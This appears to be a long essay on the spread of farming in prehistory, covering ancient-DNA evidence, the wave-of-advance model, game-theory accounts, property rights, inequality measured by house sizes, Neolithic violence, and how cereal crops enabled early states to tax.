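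LaPolice and colleagues then simulated the expansion to estimate how often foragers joined the farmers. In the best-fitting simulation, about one forager a year converted for every 1,000 farmers at the frontier, and fewer than 3% of matings were between the two groups. Small changes in the conversion rate have large effects because converts' descendants also farm and move on. At three conversions per 1,000 farmers a year, farmer ancestry would have ended up below 50% across most of the simulated map.

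A population can have mostly farmer ancestry even if farmers did not kill the foragers. Suppose farmers fill an area at 20 times the foragers' density, the ratio that LaPolice and colleagues use, and every forager then joins them. Foragers would contribute only 1 part in 21 of the later ancestry, or about 5%, which is close to the figure for early farmers in Germany. Violence, disease or fewer surviving children among the foragers could also produce that share.

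Adoption was more important at the edges of Europe. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* describes a gradual change in the Baltic region, with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers. On the lower Danube, a Copper Age person from Romania had mostly forager ancestry, with a smaller but sizeable share from farmers.

In southwest Asia, where farming began, it spread without any large change in ancestry. Local foragers in central Anatolia took up farming themselves, and their descendants carried it into Europe. LaPolice and colleagues showed that farming could still have spread through southwest Asia mainly because farmers multiplied and moved. In their simulations, it did so even when farmers converted foragers at 5 to 100 times the European rate, and local ancestry survived almost everywhere. Researchers have usually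 concluded from the ancestry evidence that ideas and techniques spread through the region more than people did, but DNA shows only that many foragers there became farmers, not whether farmers had moved in among them first.

On Gotland, marine foragers held out for over 500 years on the same island as farmers, and most of the mixing in their ancestry happened before that period. Fraser and colleagues report that after about 2700 BC only the foragers' culture remained. Farming's advantage in numbers evidently did not always decide the outcome, at least where the sea provided plenty of food and the farmers were few.

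### The wave-of-advance model

In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled the spread of farming as a wave. Farmers have children, some of the children settle a little further away, and the edge of the farmed area moves outwards. The speed of the edge is:

speed = 2√(rD)

Here r is the yearly growth rate of the farming population where land is still plentiful. D measures how far people move, and equals the average squared distance moved in a given time, divided by four times that time.

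The formula comes from the very edge of the advance, where farmers are too few to compete with one another. Suppose their density there falls with distance x as e^(−kx), so that a larger k means a steeper edge. Population growth raises the density at rate r, and people arriving from more crowded land raise it at rate Dk². A wave of this shape moving at speed v raises the density at any fixed point at rate vk. Growth and arrivals together must equal this increase, so vk = r + Dk², or v = r/k + Dk. The lowest possible speed is 2√(rD), which occurs when k = √(r/D). A population that starts in a limited area settles to this speed.

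A D of 15 square km a year corresponds to a typical move of about 39 km per 25-year generation. With that D and r = 0.03 a year, rD is 0.45, its square root is about 0.67, and the speed is about 1.3 km a year. At that speed, farmers would cross 3,000 km in about 2,200 years.

Radiocarbon dates from early farming sites give similar speeds for the spread of farming. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza estimated 1.08 km a year for Europe, and a later study found 0.6 to 1.3 km. These are averages, and the pace varied widely. Farming spread faster along the Mediterranean coast and the Danube and Rhine, and more slowly in the north, where crops from southwest Asia did poorly in the cold and wet.

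*Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* reports that Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza took the match between predicted and measured speeds as a sign that farming had spread mainly through migration. The match is weak evidence because nobody has measured how far prehistoric farmers moved. Researchers take D, the model's measure of that movement, from recent farming populations or choose a value that gives the right speed. With 3% annual growth, a speed of 1 km a year requires a D of only about 8.3 km² a year. LaPolice and colleagues chose D to fit the speed in one version of their model. They also found that realistic rates of conversion to farming barely change the speed, adding about 0.5% in the European case, so the evidence that farmers replaced foragers comes from ancestry rather than speed.

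The speed also depends on a growth rate much higher than the long-run averages for prehistoric populations:

| Growth per year (r) | Speed if D = 15 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.34 km a year |
| 1% | 0.77 km a year |
| 0.04% | 0.15 km a year |

At the lowest rate, the long-run average that Zahid and colleagues found, farmers would have taken nearly 20,000 years to cross Europe. If the model is roughly right, populations at the frontier grew far faster than that, and growth slowed as the land behind them filled up. At 3% a year, a settlement grows tenfold in about 77 years. Pioneer families may therefore have eaten well for about three generations before they had to move on or live with less.

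The formula includes neither welfare nor the number of people the land can finally support. Farmers advance as long as enough of their children survive where land is free, even if those children are short and often ill. Farmers can therefore replace foragers without anyone deciding that farming is better. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the case as an example of an outcome that competition produced and nobody chose.

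### A game in which both groups lose

Foragers who faced farming neighbours had a choice, but sensible choices could have left everyone worse off. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two neighbouring groups each decide whether to forage or farm. Each cell gives the welfare of group A, then that of group B.

| | B forages | B farms |
|---|---|---|
| A forages | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A farms | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

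If B forages, A gets 12 by farming and 10 by foraging. If B farms, A gets 7 by farming and 4 by foraging. Farming is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B. Both groups therefore farm and get 7 each, although each would have got 10 if both had foraged. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither group has made a mistake, since a group that went back to foraging while the other farmed would drop from 7 to 4.

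The result depends on three features of the payoffs. A group that farms while its neighbour forages must do better than it did as a forager, for example because its larger numbers let it take the neighbour's land. A group that keeps foraging beside farmers must do very badly. And when both groups farm, their advantages in numbers must cancel out, leaving both with the crowding and extra work.

The outcome depends on the payoffs. If a lone farming group got only 9 instead of 12, neither group would want to start farming, and both could go on foraging indefinitely. If both had somehow started, they could still become stuck in farming, because a group that returned to foraging would get 4. If a lone farming group still got 12 but foragers beside farmers got 8 instead of 4, perhaps because they had a rich coast, one group would farm and the other would forage. That resembles the centuries of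 coexistence on Gotland.

An agreement to keep foraging would have been hard to enforce, because a region held dozens of groups and the change from tending wild plants to farming was so gradual that nobody could have said when a neighbour had broken the agreement. In principle, two groups that met repeatedly could have kept to such an agreement if each threatened to farm when the other did. A group that broke it would gain 2 once and then lose 3 in every later period, so the threat works if each group gives the next period at least 40% of the weight it gives the present one.

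### The cost of defending stores

Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) argue in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition* that the risk of theft creates a game of this kind. Foragers under attack can flee into the forest and lose little, but farmers who fled would leave behind their houses, herds and stored grain, so they have to spend time on walls, weapons and guard duty. The people and weapons that protect a village can also raid the next one, so each group's defences force its neighbours to devote more to their own.

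In the model, two equal groups divide their labour between hunting, farming and "warfare", which covers guarding and stealing food. Each group consumes what it keeps plus what it steals. Hunting and farming both have diminishing returns, so a little farming is always worth adding, even if it is less productive than hunting. But as farming improves, both groups do more of it, have more to lose, and move more labour into warfare.

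Better farming reduces consumption if farm food is much more exposed to theft than hunted food and farming is still fairly unproductive. If output rises with labour to the power 1 − a, a shift in military strength must change losses of farm food more than 1/(1 − a) times as much as it changes losses of hunted food, or more than twice as much when a is 0.5. Farming must still be fairly unproductive because the gains from large enough improvements eventually outweigh the resources used for defence.

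Rowthorn and Seabright give an example in which a small improvement in farming becomes available. For each unit of improvement, a group that adopts it alone gains 2.51 and its neighbour loses 2.87. If the neighbour adopts it too, both end up 0.36 worse off than before. As in the simpler game, each group does better by adopting the improvement whether or not its neighbour does.

The size of the effect depends on how much labour goes into defence. In the three cases where consumption falls, groups devote 22%, 33% or 55% of their labour to defence when consumption is lowest. Rowthorn and Seabright consider 55% rather extreme, but they take their example of the dilemma from that case and say the other two produce the same pattern.

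Some early villagers did heavy work that looks defensive. At Jericho they cut a massive ditch into rock without metal tools, and the small Neolithic village of Banpo in China had a ditch too. But archaeologists cannot tell from a ditch what share of all working hours people spent on defence, and guarding herds or fields leaves almost no trace. Rowthorn and Seabright also built their model to explain a fall in nutrition, but the skeletal evidence for that fall is less consistent than they assumed. The model shows that competition could have made farmers poorer even without population growth. It applies best to places such as southwest Asia, where neighbouring groups took up farming, and less well to most of Europe, where farmers largely replaced the foragers.

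### Property rights and the first crops

Theft within a group could have stopped farming from starting. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, describe two men among the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, who tried planting rice. Other Batek harvested it and shared it with the whole group, as their rules about large amounts of food required, and the two men gave up.

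Clearing and planting a field is worthwhile only if others are likely to leave the crop alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planting is worth 12 to someone who keeps the harvest and 2 to someone who loses most of it, while foraging is worth 10. Planting is then better than foraging only if the chance of keeping the harvest is above 80%. One person cannot establish property rights alone, so enough of the group must respect them before anyone gains from farming.

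Property rights were in turn hard to establish without farming. Wild animals move and wild plants grow over large areas, so foragers would often have disagreed about who owned what. In one sample, recent foragers used about 60 square km for every five people. A family of five could get over two-thirds of its calories from one hectare of early Neolithic wheat, an area small enough to mark out and watch.

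In 2013 Bowles and Choi concluded that farming and property must have developed together, and that neither could have driven the other alone (Santa Fe Institute, 2013). By 2019 they thought property had probably come first in most cases, among the few foragers who had settled beside rich, concentrated wild food. These people already owned houses, stores or fishing gear, and could extend the same ownership rules to crops. At Huaca Prieta in Peru, for example, people seem to have fished with their own nets and floats before they grew crops intensively. Once such rules existed, farming could spread within a group even if it yielded less food per hour, because crops and tame animals caused fewer ownership disputes than wild food did.

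The theory helps explain why farming was rare. In northern Australia, people lived on land suited to several crops and borrowed technology from farmers in the region, but did not farm. Small-scale societies also tend to rely on farming and herding either heavily or very little. Of 870 that ethnographers described, 46% got either at most 15% or at least 85% of their food this way, and only 21% got between 35% and 65%. If people added farming wherever it was worthwhile, mixed economies should have been more common. But competition since the Neolithic could have produced the same pattern by eliminating mixed economies.

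Property rules alone were not enough for farming to begin. Foragers in California owned boats, stores and bead money but did not farm before Europeans arrived. Bowles and Choi also accept that chance changes in behaviour could take far too long to shift the rules of a village of a hundred families. They think people in such places may instead have agreed on new rules.

*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* also explains farming by its effect on conflict. Raids or population growth push foragers into larger groups, where they argue more about sharing. Growing crops lets each household control its own food while the group stays together. On this account, outside pressure can lead a group to farm even when no farmers live nearby.

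### Climate and the competitive ratchet

None of these models explains why farming began in so many places within a few thousand years. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the ice-age climate made farming impossible. Large areas were dry, the air held little of the carbon dioxide plants need, and temperatures could change sharply within a decade or two. Sediments off California record water temperature swings of about 8°C during the last ice age, compared with about 2°C since. People who relied on a few plants could not have coped with such changes, and developing the skills and tools for farming required long periods of stable climate.

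The climate has been far steadier for the past 11,600 years than it was before. Richerson and colleagues argue that this made farming compulsory in the long run. Groups that got more food from their land grew larger and put pressure on smaller neighbours, who had to copy them, move or disappear. They call this process a "competitive ratchet", because each step towards more intensive food production was hard to reverse.

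The timing fits well, since no known case of lasting farming is older than the stable climate. But Matranga points out that some inhabited areas near the equator had suitable conditions for tens of thousands of years without farming. Bowles and Choi give climate a less direct role, in which steadier weather first let more foragers settle and develop property rights.

The claim that farming was "compulsory in the long run" is also hard to test, because a group that never farmed may not have had enough time. Australia had over 11,000 years of stable climate before Europeans arrived. The ratchet can explain why farming didn't take hold there only if no group ever began to farm seriously and put pressure on its neighbours. Competition makes farming hard to resist once a nearby group has started, so it doesn't explain why the first groups did.

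### Accounts based on choice

In Matranga's model, people settle because they prefer a steady food supply to a larger but seasonal one, and farming follows. The model also predicts that neighbours copy farmers sooner where seasons are harsher, because they have more to gain from storing food. Matranga found that farming began about 1,000 years earlier where the difference between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger.

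This supports a link between seasons and farming, but does not show that neighbouring foragers chose to farm. The data show when farming reached a place, but not who farmed there. In most of Europe the farmers were largely migrants, so an early date may mean that their crops did well and their numbers grew quickly. Seasonal climates could have sped up the replacement of foragers as well as their adoption of farming.

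Other accounts suggest that people began farming for things they liked. The archaeologist Brian Hayden has argued that ambitious hosts raised crops and animals for feasts, where they competed for status and followers. People might also have grown cereals for beer, or for foods that were pleasant but not essential. These motives could explain why well-fed foragers kept small gardens. They explain less well why whole populations came to depend on a few starchy crops. Competition between hosts can also leave everyone working harder for the same status, if each has to put on a bigger feast to keep up.

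### Evidence that could separate pressure from preference

LaPolice and colleagues stress that their conversion rate covers willing and unwilling converts alike. Archaeologists would need evidence about the circumstances in which people changed:

| Evidence | If neighbours forced adoption | If foragers preferred farming |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After farmers took nearby land or game declined | While wild food was still plentiful |
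| Health just before the change | Worse than among foragers far from farmers | No worse |
| What people adopted | Most of their food supply within a few generations | A few useful crops or animals at first |
| Signs of conflict | Injuries, defended sites, moves to poorer land | Mainly trade and visits |

No single line of evidence would be enough, since a drought could also harm health and reduce game. The most useful comparison would be between foragers who lived near farmers and foragers of similar ancestry and environment who lived far from them.

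The first farmers had no farming neighbours, so the pressure in the payoff game cannot explain how farming began. Bowles and Choi cite cemetery evidence that the population of the Levant had been stable or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began. This counts against crowding as the cause, although cemeteries are an uncertain guide to population growth.

The Baltic is one of the better candidates for a place where later foragers took up farming because they preferred it, since change there was gradual and few farmers moved in. However, slow pressure from a distance could have produced a similar pattern. In Australia, people who knew of farming but had no farmers competing for their land kept foraging, which suggests that knowing about farming was not enough to make it attractive. But the Batek case shows that some people may want to farm and be unable to keep what they grow,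 so continued foraging does not prove that everyone preferred it.

The forager men among the ancestors of later German farmers are harder to explain. If farmers had mainly captured foragers as wives, the extra forager ancestry should have come through women. The men may have joined farming villages willingly, joined because they had lost their hunting grounds, or taken the villages over. Chemical traces in teeth could show whether the first such men grew up on wild food, and their graves and injuries might show how the farmers treated them.

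## How stored food and inherited land changed inequality and violence

Once farmers could keep what they grew, parents could leave fields, herds and stores to their children. But in most regions, houses in farming villages stayed fairly equal in size for more than a thousand years after farming became common. This suggests that the deep class divisions Diamond attributed to stored food did not appear quickly.

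### How small differences grow over generations

Suppose one household has a good harvest and its neighbour a bad one. The first lends grain, and the neighbour repays with labour or, after several bad years, with land. The lender's children inherit a larger farm, so they are more likely to have grain to lend in the next bad year. This can happen only if a household can store its grain, stop others from taking it and pass on its land.

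Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, put this into a simple model:

household's wealth = b × parents' wealth + (1 − b) × average wealth + luck

Wealth is expressed as a logarithm, and b measures how closely children's wealth follows their parents'. Luck covers illness, accidents and windfalls. If parents have ten times the typical wealth and b is 0.6, their children can expect about four times the typical wealth and their grandchildren 2.3 times. If b is 0.1, the children can expect only 1.3 times the typical wealth, and the grandchildren almost exactly the typical amount.

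Inequality, measured as the variance of wealth, settles at the variance of luck divided by (1 − b²). If everyone starts equal, luck has a variance of 1 and b is 0.6, inequality is 1 in the first generation, 1.36 in the second and 1.49 in the third, and it levels off at 1.56. If b is 0.9, it eventually reaches 5.3.

The researchers estimated b for 21 recent and historical populations, including these:

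| Population | Kind of wealth | b |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza foragers | Foraging returns | 0.05 |
| Ache foragers | Hunting returns | 0.08 |
| Tsimane forager-farmers | Household utensils | 0.02 |
| Kipsigis farmers | Land | 0.36 |
| Kipsigis farmers | Livestock | 0.64 |
| German farmers, 17th to 19th centuries | Land | 0.61 |

The two foraging figures are imprecise because they come from only 33 and 49 pairs of parents and children. Foragers also inherit some advantages, such as body size. Even so, herders and farmers with scarce land were far more unequal than foragers, while people who farmed by hand and had plenty of land were about as equal as foragers. But a b of 0.6 raises inequality by only about half, so very unequal societies must have had larger gains and losses from luck or stronger inheritance.

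### What house sizes show

Archaeologists usually measure ancient inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all households have the same amount, to nearly 1, when one has almost everything. It equals the average difference between two households divided by twice the mean. In a village with houses of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres, the mean is 40 and the average difference between two houses is 20, so the Gini is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If the largest house grows to 110 square metres, the mean rises to 50, the average difference to 40 and the Gini to 0.40.

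House size is a rough guide to wealth. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* compares ancient houses with modern property data and finds that differences in house size follow differences in income but tend to understate those in wealth. Large families may also need large houses, and the homes of enslaved people often leave little trace.

In 2017 the archaeologist Tim Kohler and colleagues compared houses at 63 sites or groups of sites. The median Gini coefficient was 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale farmers and 0.35 for larger farming societies, according to Washington State University's *Charting wealth inequality across millennia*. The results suggested that inequality rose with farming, but they provided little evidence of how quickly.

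In a later and much larger project, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) analysed 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites. They dated each site by the number of years since farming had become common nearby.

| Years since farming became common | Sites | Mean Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
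| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

Most of the rise came after about 1,500 years, or 60 generations. The mix of regions differs between rows, which exaggerates or hides some of the change. For example, almost a third of the sites in the third row are in central Mexico, and about two-thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain.

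In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) used the same data to compare inequality in nine regions over the 2,000 years before and after farming became common. They found a slight rise overall, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Some regions, such as the Andes, had too few sites to tell whether inequality changed.

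The delay looks even longer in western Eurasia. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, find that high inequality there was rare and short-lived before about 5,300 years ago. They put the start of lasting inequality at least four thousand years after farming began. Part of the difference comes from counting from the beginning of farming, which took a long time to become common in the places where it started.

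Lasting inequality took longest to develop in the Carpathian Basin, a large plain in central Europe. Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues (2025), in *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, found no lasting rise between about 6000 and 1000 BC. Ginis based on houses averaged 0.21, and earlier and later sites did not differ significantly. That comparison is weak because only 11 of the sites with house measurements are from the Bronze Age. However, cemeteries also support the finding of no lasting rise, since Ginis based on grave goods, which are usually much higher than those based on houses, went only from 0.73 to 0.75.

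Early farmers may have stayed equal because they had little to spare, or because they stopped anyone from becoming much richer than the rest. Bowles (2026), in *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*, favours the second explanation and points to shared stores, public meals and the destruction of productive goods so that nobody could inherit them. *But some were more equal than others* reports that inequality at Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in Anatolia, rose for a time and then fell, perhaps because residents acted against it. Households there had similar access to staple foods throughout. But Kerig and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much such customs reduced inequality, and low output could also explain many of the equal houses.

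Average house size also increased over the long run. *Kuznets at -7000* (Kohler, Green and Ortman, 2026) takes this as a sign that living standards rose, which conflicts with the Malthusian prediction that population growth absorbs every gain. But larger houses could have held more people, animals or grain, so house size is weaker evidence about welfare than skeletons are.

### Land, oxen and large settlements

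Scarce land is the best-supported explanation for the later rise in inequality. While land is plentiful, a household can farm only as much as its members can work, and a poor family can clear a field of its own. Once the good land has owners, latecomers have to work for the owners or farm worse land.

Kohler and colleagues cite a model by the economists Dow and Reed in which population growth makes workers poorer and landowners richer, even if farming methods stay the same. Suppose a worker can produce 10 units of food on the best land and 8 on land that anyone may use. The owner of the best land must leave the worker 8 units, because the worker could get that much on the open land, and keeps the other 2. If the population grows until the remaining open land yields only 5 units per worker, the worker gets 5 and the owner keeps 5.

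House sizes fit this account. In *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that the mean Gini coefficient for house size was 0.24 at 734 sites where labour was scarcer than land, and 0.39 at 442 sites where land or other property was scarcer. After they controlled for this difference and for hemisphere, inequality did not rise significantly with time since farming began. In *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023) found that Pueblo villages were more unequal when less unoccupied farmland remained.

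The evidence on draught animals is mixed. The 2017 study found that inequality kept rising in Eurasia but levelled off in the Americas, where nobody had oxen or horses. It argued that ploughing with animals let rich farmers take over land and left others with none. But Kerig and colleagues find no clear rise after ploughing became common, and suggest that farms may have become more equal where each needed one team of oxen and land was still plentiful. Oxen may therefore have increased inequality mainly after land ran short. The American pattern is also uncertain. Bogaard and colleagues find that inequality there rose and then fell, while Kohler and colleagues, who analyse large and small settlements separately, describe it as still growing quickly when Europeans arrived.

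Inequality also depended on whether a settlement was linked to larger ones. Small settlements outside any larger network had Ginis of about 0.25 or less, with or without farming. Almost all the increase in inequality occurred where villages were linked to larger centres. In the thousands of years before large empires, the largest settlements had Ginis about 0.10 higher than small ones. Trade, tribute and good land could have enriched some households in these centres. Moving to a town also separated people from the neighbours who had expected them to share. But Kohler and colleagues cannot tell how much large centres created inequality and how much unequal wealth helped create the centres.

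Large cities with scarce land were not always highly unequal. Houses were fairly equal in Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley. Bogaard and colleagues think shared forms of government kept inequality down there.

Some foragers were as unequal as later farmers. On the Northwest Coast of North America, people could catch large numbers of salmon at known places and dry them for the winter. In the 2025 data, 16 fishing and foraging settlements there, from about 1000 BC to AD 900, had Ginis of up to 0.38. Kohler and colleagues cite higher figures for foragers in western Siberia who built fortified settlements before 6000 BC. These cases contradict Diamond's claim that only farmers could support an elite. A good fishing spot, like a good field, is valuable, limited and defensible. However, fishing does not always lead to strong inheritance. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues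 put b at only 0.12 for boat shares among the Lamalera, settled fishers in Indonesia.

### Violence among farmers and foragers

Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, use evidence from skeletons to argue that Neolithic Europe was less peaceful than archaeologists once thought. They also argue that growing competition and inequality encouraged larger-scale fighting.

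Some of the worst violence came early, when attackers massacred whole communities of Linearbandkeramik farmers in Central Europe in the centuries before about 4900 BC. At Halberstadt in Germany, killers struck their victims on the back of the head and threw the bodies into a mass grave. Nearly all the dead were men from elsewhere, so *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* interprets the deaths as executions, perhaps of captives. In the Spanish Pyrenees, attackers shot adults in the head with arrows and beat adults and children, according to *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*.

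These massacres happened while most farming villages still had fairly equal houses, so inequality within villages is unlikely to have been the main cause. Each Gini compares only the houses within one settlement, so inequality between villages remains a possible cause. Stored food, livestock and fields also gave attackers something to take, as in Rowthorn and Seabright's model.

Later fighting may have been more organised. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* reports on 338 people from a burial site in northern Spain, dating from about 3380 to 3000 BC. Of these, 23% had injuries consistent with violence, and 10% had injuries that had not healed before death. The true number of victims was probably higher, because an arrow can kill without touching bone. But a community may have used the site for people who died in a conflict, so the figures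 do not measure a typical farmer's risk.

Scholars dispute whether foragers were less violent than farmers. Some cite high rates of killing among recent foragers and cemeteries such as Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, where many of the people buried thousands of years before farming had weapon injuries. Others reply that colonists and farming neighbours had disrupted the lives of recent foragers, and that a few violent cemeteries cannot represent all the foragers who left no injured skeletons. In Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, the economist Brad DeLong doubts that farming made life more violent overall. He suggests that having to deal with the same neighbours repeatedly may have restrained settled people.

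Mobile foragers leave fewer cemeteries than farmers do, so massacres of foragers are harder to find. The Neolithic evidence shows that early farmers could be extremely violent, but it does not show that they were more likely than foragers to die violently.

### Women's work and status

Diamond's claim that farming made life worse for women is plausible but poorly tested. The strongest evidence is that settled Agta mothers have more children than mobile ones. More births mean more time pregnant and nursing, and more danger from childbirth.

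The evidence on whether farming increased women's work is mixed. Agta women who do more farm work have less leisure, but Tsimane women, who grow crops, spend less energy getting food than Hadza women, who forage. Arm bones from Neolithic Italy suggest that men and women did different tasks, but do not show whether women worked longer than foraging women had.

Differences in status between men and women are even harder to recover. House sizes cannot reveal inequality between a husband and wife who shared a house. The short women of early Central European farming villages may have grown up in families that favoured boys, but there is no comparable sample of local forager women to show whether this began with farming. Among the people at the Spanish burial site whose sex researchers could estimate, men had almost all the unhealed injuries. This suggests that men did most of the fighting, but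 skeletons would not show which women were captured or widowed.

Inequality between the sexes can exist without much inequality in wealth. Kerig and colleagues describe six recent farming communities in New Guinea with an average Gini of 0.25, close to that of early farming sites, yet men dominated politics there. Some leaders, known as "big men", gained prestige by giving away pigs and shells, so their power did not show in the size of their houses. Neolithic villages with equal houses could have had similar leaders.

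### When people became less free

Farming made it harder to leave, but early farmers could often start again elsewhere. In the Carpathian Basin, large villages repeatedly broke up and their people spread out. Duffy and colleagues interpret this partly as a rejection of emerging leaders. A leader who demanded too much could lose his followers as long as they had somewhere to go.

People lost this protection as good land filled up and owners passed it to their children. Farming contributed by supporting a larger population, but in most regions the effect took many generations. Settled foragers could lose their freedom in a similar way when a few families controlled the best fishing places. These later conditions therefore probably reduced most people's freedom more than the first farming did, even before states added taxes and forced labour. This conclusion is less certain for women, because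 open land helps only people who can leave their household, and archaeologists do not know how many Neolithic women could.

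## How grain made early states able to tax and coerce

Mesopotamia had settled villages, irrigation and towns about two thousand years before states such as Uruk appeared, so these were not enough to create a state. Scott argues in *Against the Grain* that rulers also needed a population that depended on grain, which is easy to tax, and enough force to keep people growing it. If he is right, farmers lost their freedom more because they depended on a few crops that others could take than because they farmed.

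### A field of wheat and a plot of cassava

Economists use "appropriability" to mean how easily someone can seize or tax a crop. Wheat is near the high end of the scale, and cassava, a tropical root crop, is near the low end.

| | Wheat | Cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Where the food grows | Above ground, in plain view | Underground |
| When it is ready | The whole field within a few weeks | At any time of year |
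| After harvest | Keeps for months or years | Soon rots |
| Water content | About 12% | About 70% |

A family that lives on one wheat harvest a year has the whole year's food in one store just after the harvest, and about half of it six months later. A family that lives on cassava and digs it up every three days never has more than 1% of its yearly food in the house. Soldiers could dig up the rest, but the work is slow and the roots would spoil on the way to a distant capital. A tonne of roots also holds only about 300 kg of dry matter, compared with about 880 kg in a tonne of grain, so moving the same amount of food as roots takes nearly three times as many porters or boats.

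A tax collector can judge a wheat crop by looking at the field, arrive when it ripens and measure out a fixed share. Scott concludes that "only the cereal grains can serve as a basis for taxation". The earliest states fit this claim. Their farmers grew wheat and barley in Mesopotamia, Egypt and the Indus valley, millet and later rice in the Yellow River valley, and maize in the Americas. Scott writes that "History records no cassava states" and says the same of yams, taro and several other crops.

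### Officials, walls and captives

A ruler who wants a fifth of every harvest has to know who farms which field and how much it yields. Scott uses the term "legibility" for how easily a state can see, count and record people and their produce. Much early writing consists of lists of grain, taxes and labour. Scott suggests that many people outside states did without writing because they associated it with tax collectors. When early states fell, writing sometimes disappeared too, as it did in Greece after the Mycenaean palaces collapsed.

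Rulers needed people to grow grain, and those people could leave. Flight from the early states was "quite common" in Scott's account, although the evidence for it is mostly in obscure legal codes. Rulers had to collect enough to feed soldiers and officials without demanding so much that they lost taxpayers. They could replace lost workers by capturing people in war, moving whole populations or buying slaves. Scott thinks city walls were partly meant to keep subjects in, and he lists walls, tax collection and officials as the main signs of a state. He regards statehood as a matter of degree, so a town with one of these features could be partly a state.

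Such states were fragile. Farming villages already risked epidemics and failed harvests, and states added heavy taxes and wars for captives.

The argument about grain is easier to test than the argument about coercion. Researchers can compare crops across hundreds of societies, but they have no similar data on how many people lived in bondage or tried to escape.

### Taxes without a surplus

Childe thought that farming first produced a surplus, which then supported rulers and specialists. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) reverse the order. They point out that Malthusian population growth should have absorbed any surplus long before an elite could live on it. But an elite could take stored grain from farmers who had none to spare, which would create a surplus.

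In a hypothetical valley, 100 farmers each produce and eat 10 units of food, the minimum that keeps their numbers steady. A ruler then takes 20% of every harvest. Each farmer is left with 8 units, so deaths exceed births and the population shrinks. The survivors each have more land, so output per farmer rises. If it reaches 12.5 units when 75 farmers remain, each pays 2.5 in tax and keeps 10. The population is stable again, and the tax feeds about 19 people who don't farm.

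In the long run, these farmers eat as much as their untaxed ancestors did. The tax causes hunger while the population is falling, and afterwards the farmers still have to give up part of what they produce. Skeletons from stable periods under such a state might therefore look no worse than earlier ones, even though its subjects had lost much of their freedom. If the ruler also protected farmers from bandits, the population might not shrink at all.

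In a formal model by Mayshar and colleagues, farmers choose between tubers, which nobody can take, and cereals, which bandits can loot or an elite can tax. If a plot yields 12 units of cereals or 9 of tubers, farmers will grow cereals as long as they lose less than a quarter of the crop. If tubers yield 11, they will switch to tubers once they lose more than a twelfth. A state has to pay for guards and collectors, so it can survive only where cereals are much more productive than tubers. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar called good land for roots and tubers a "curse of plenty" because it prevented states from forming, though it would have been an advantage for a farmer who wanted to avoid taxes.

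The model presents rulers more favorably than Scott does. In the model, even a selfish elite leaves farmers better off than bandits would, because it can commit to a fixed tax rate and employs no more tax collectors than there would otherwise be bandits. But this compares life under a state with constant looting, not with life in a peaceful village. The model also assumes that rulers keep their tax commitments, and it leaves out slavery.

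### Do states follow grain or good land?

Mayshar and colleagues tested whether states arose from surplus or from appropriability, meaning how easily a crop can be taxed or seized. States should be most common on productive land if surplus created them, and where cereals greatly outperform roots and tubers if appropriability did. The researchers used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 societies that anthropologists described mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It scores political hierarchy from 1, for societies with no authority above the local community, to 5, for large states.

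Comparing hierarchy with the crops societies actually grew could mislead, because rulers may have ordered their subjects to grow grain. The researchers therefore used estimates of the calories per hectare each crop could yield in the local climate, using only rainfall and simple farming methods. They predicted each society's main crop from the calorie advantage of cereals over roots and tubers, then related hierarchy to the predicted crop. Rulers cannot change the climate, so this largely avoids reverse causation.

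Growing cereals raised a society's hierarchy score by about 1.2 levels, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for cereals. Cereal growers also had heavier taxes, by about one point on a scale from 0 to 2, but only 56 societies had the necessary data. The effects of cereals and land productivity are difficult to separate because land that favours cereals is usually productive too, with a correlation of almost 0.8 between the two measures.

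Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated *The Origin of the State* under the same title. They reproduced the main results but found them sensitive to reasonable changes. When they capped the highest 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimate that also accounted for land productivity fell by half and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.19). Adding broad climate zones to the analysis also removed the clear effect in some versions. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy, whether they grew cereals or tubers. The Atlas is therefore weak evidence that cereals mattered more than farming in general.

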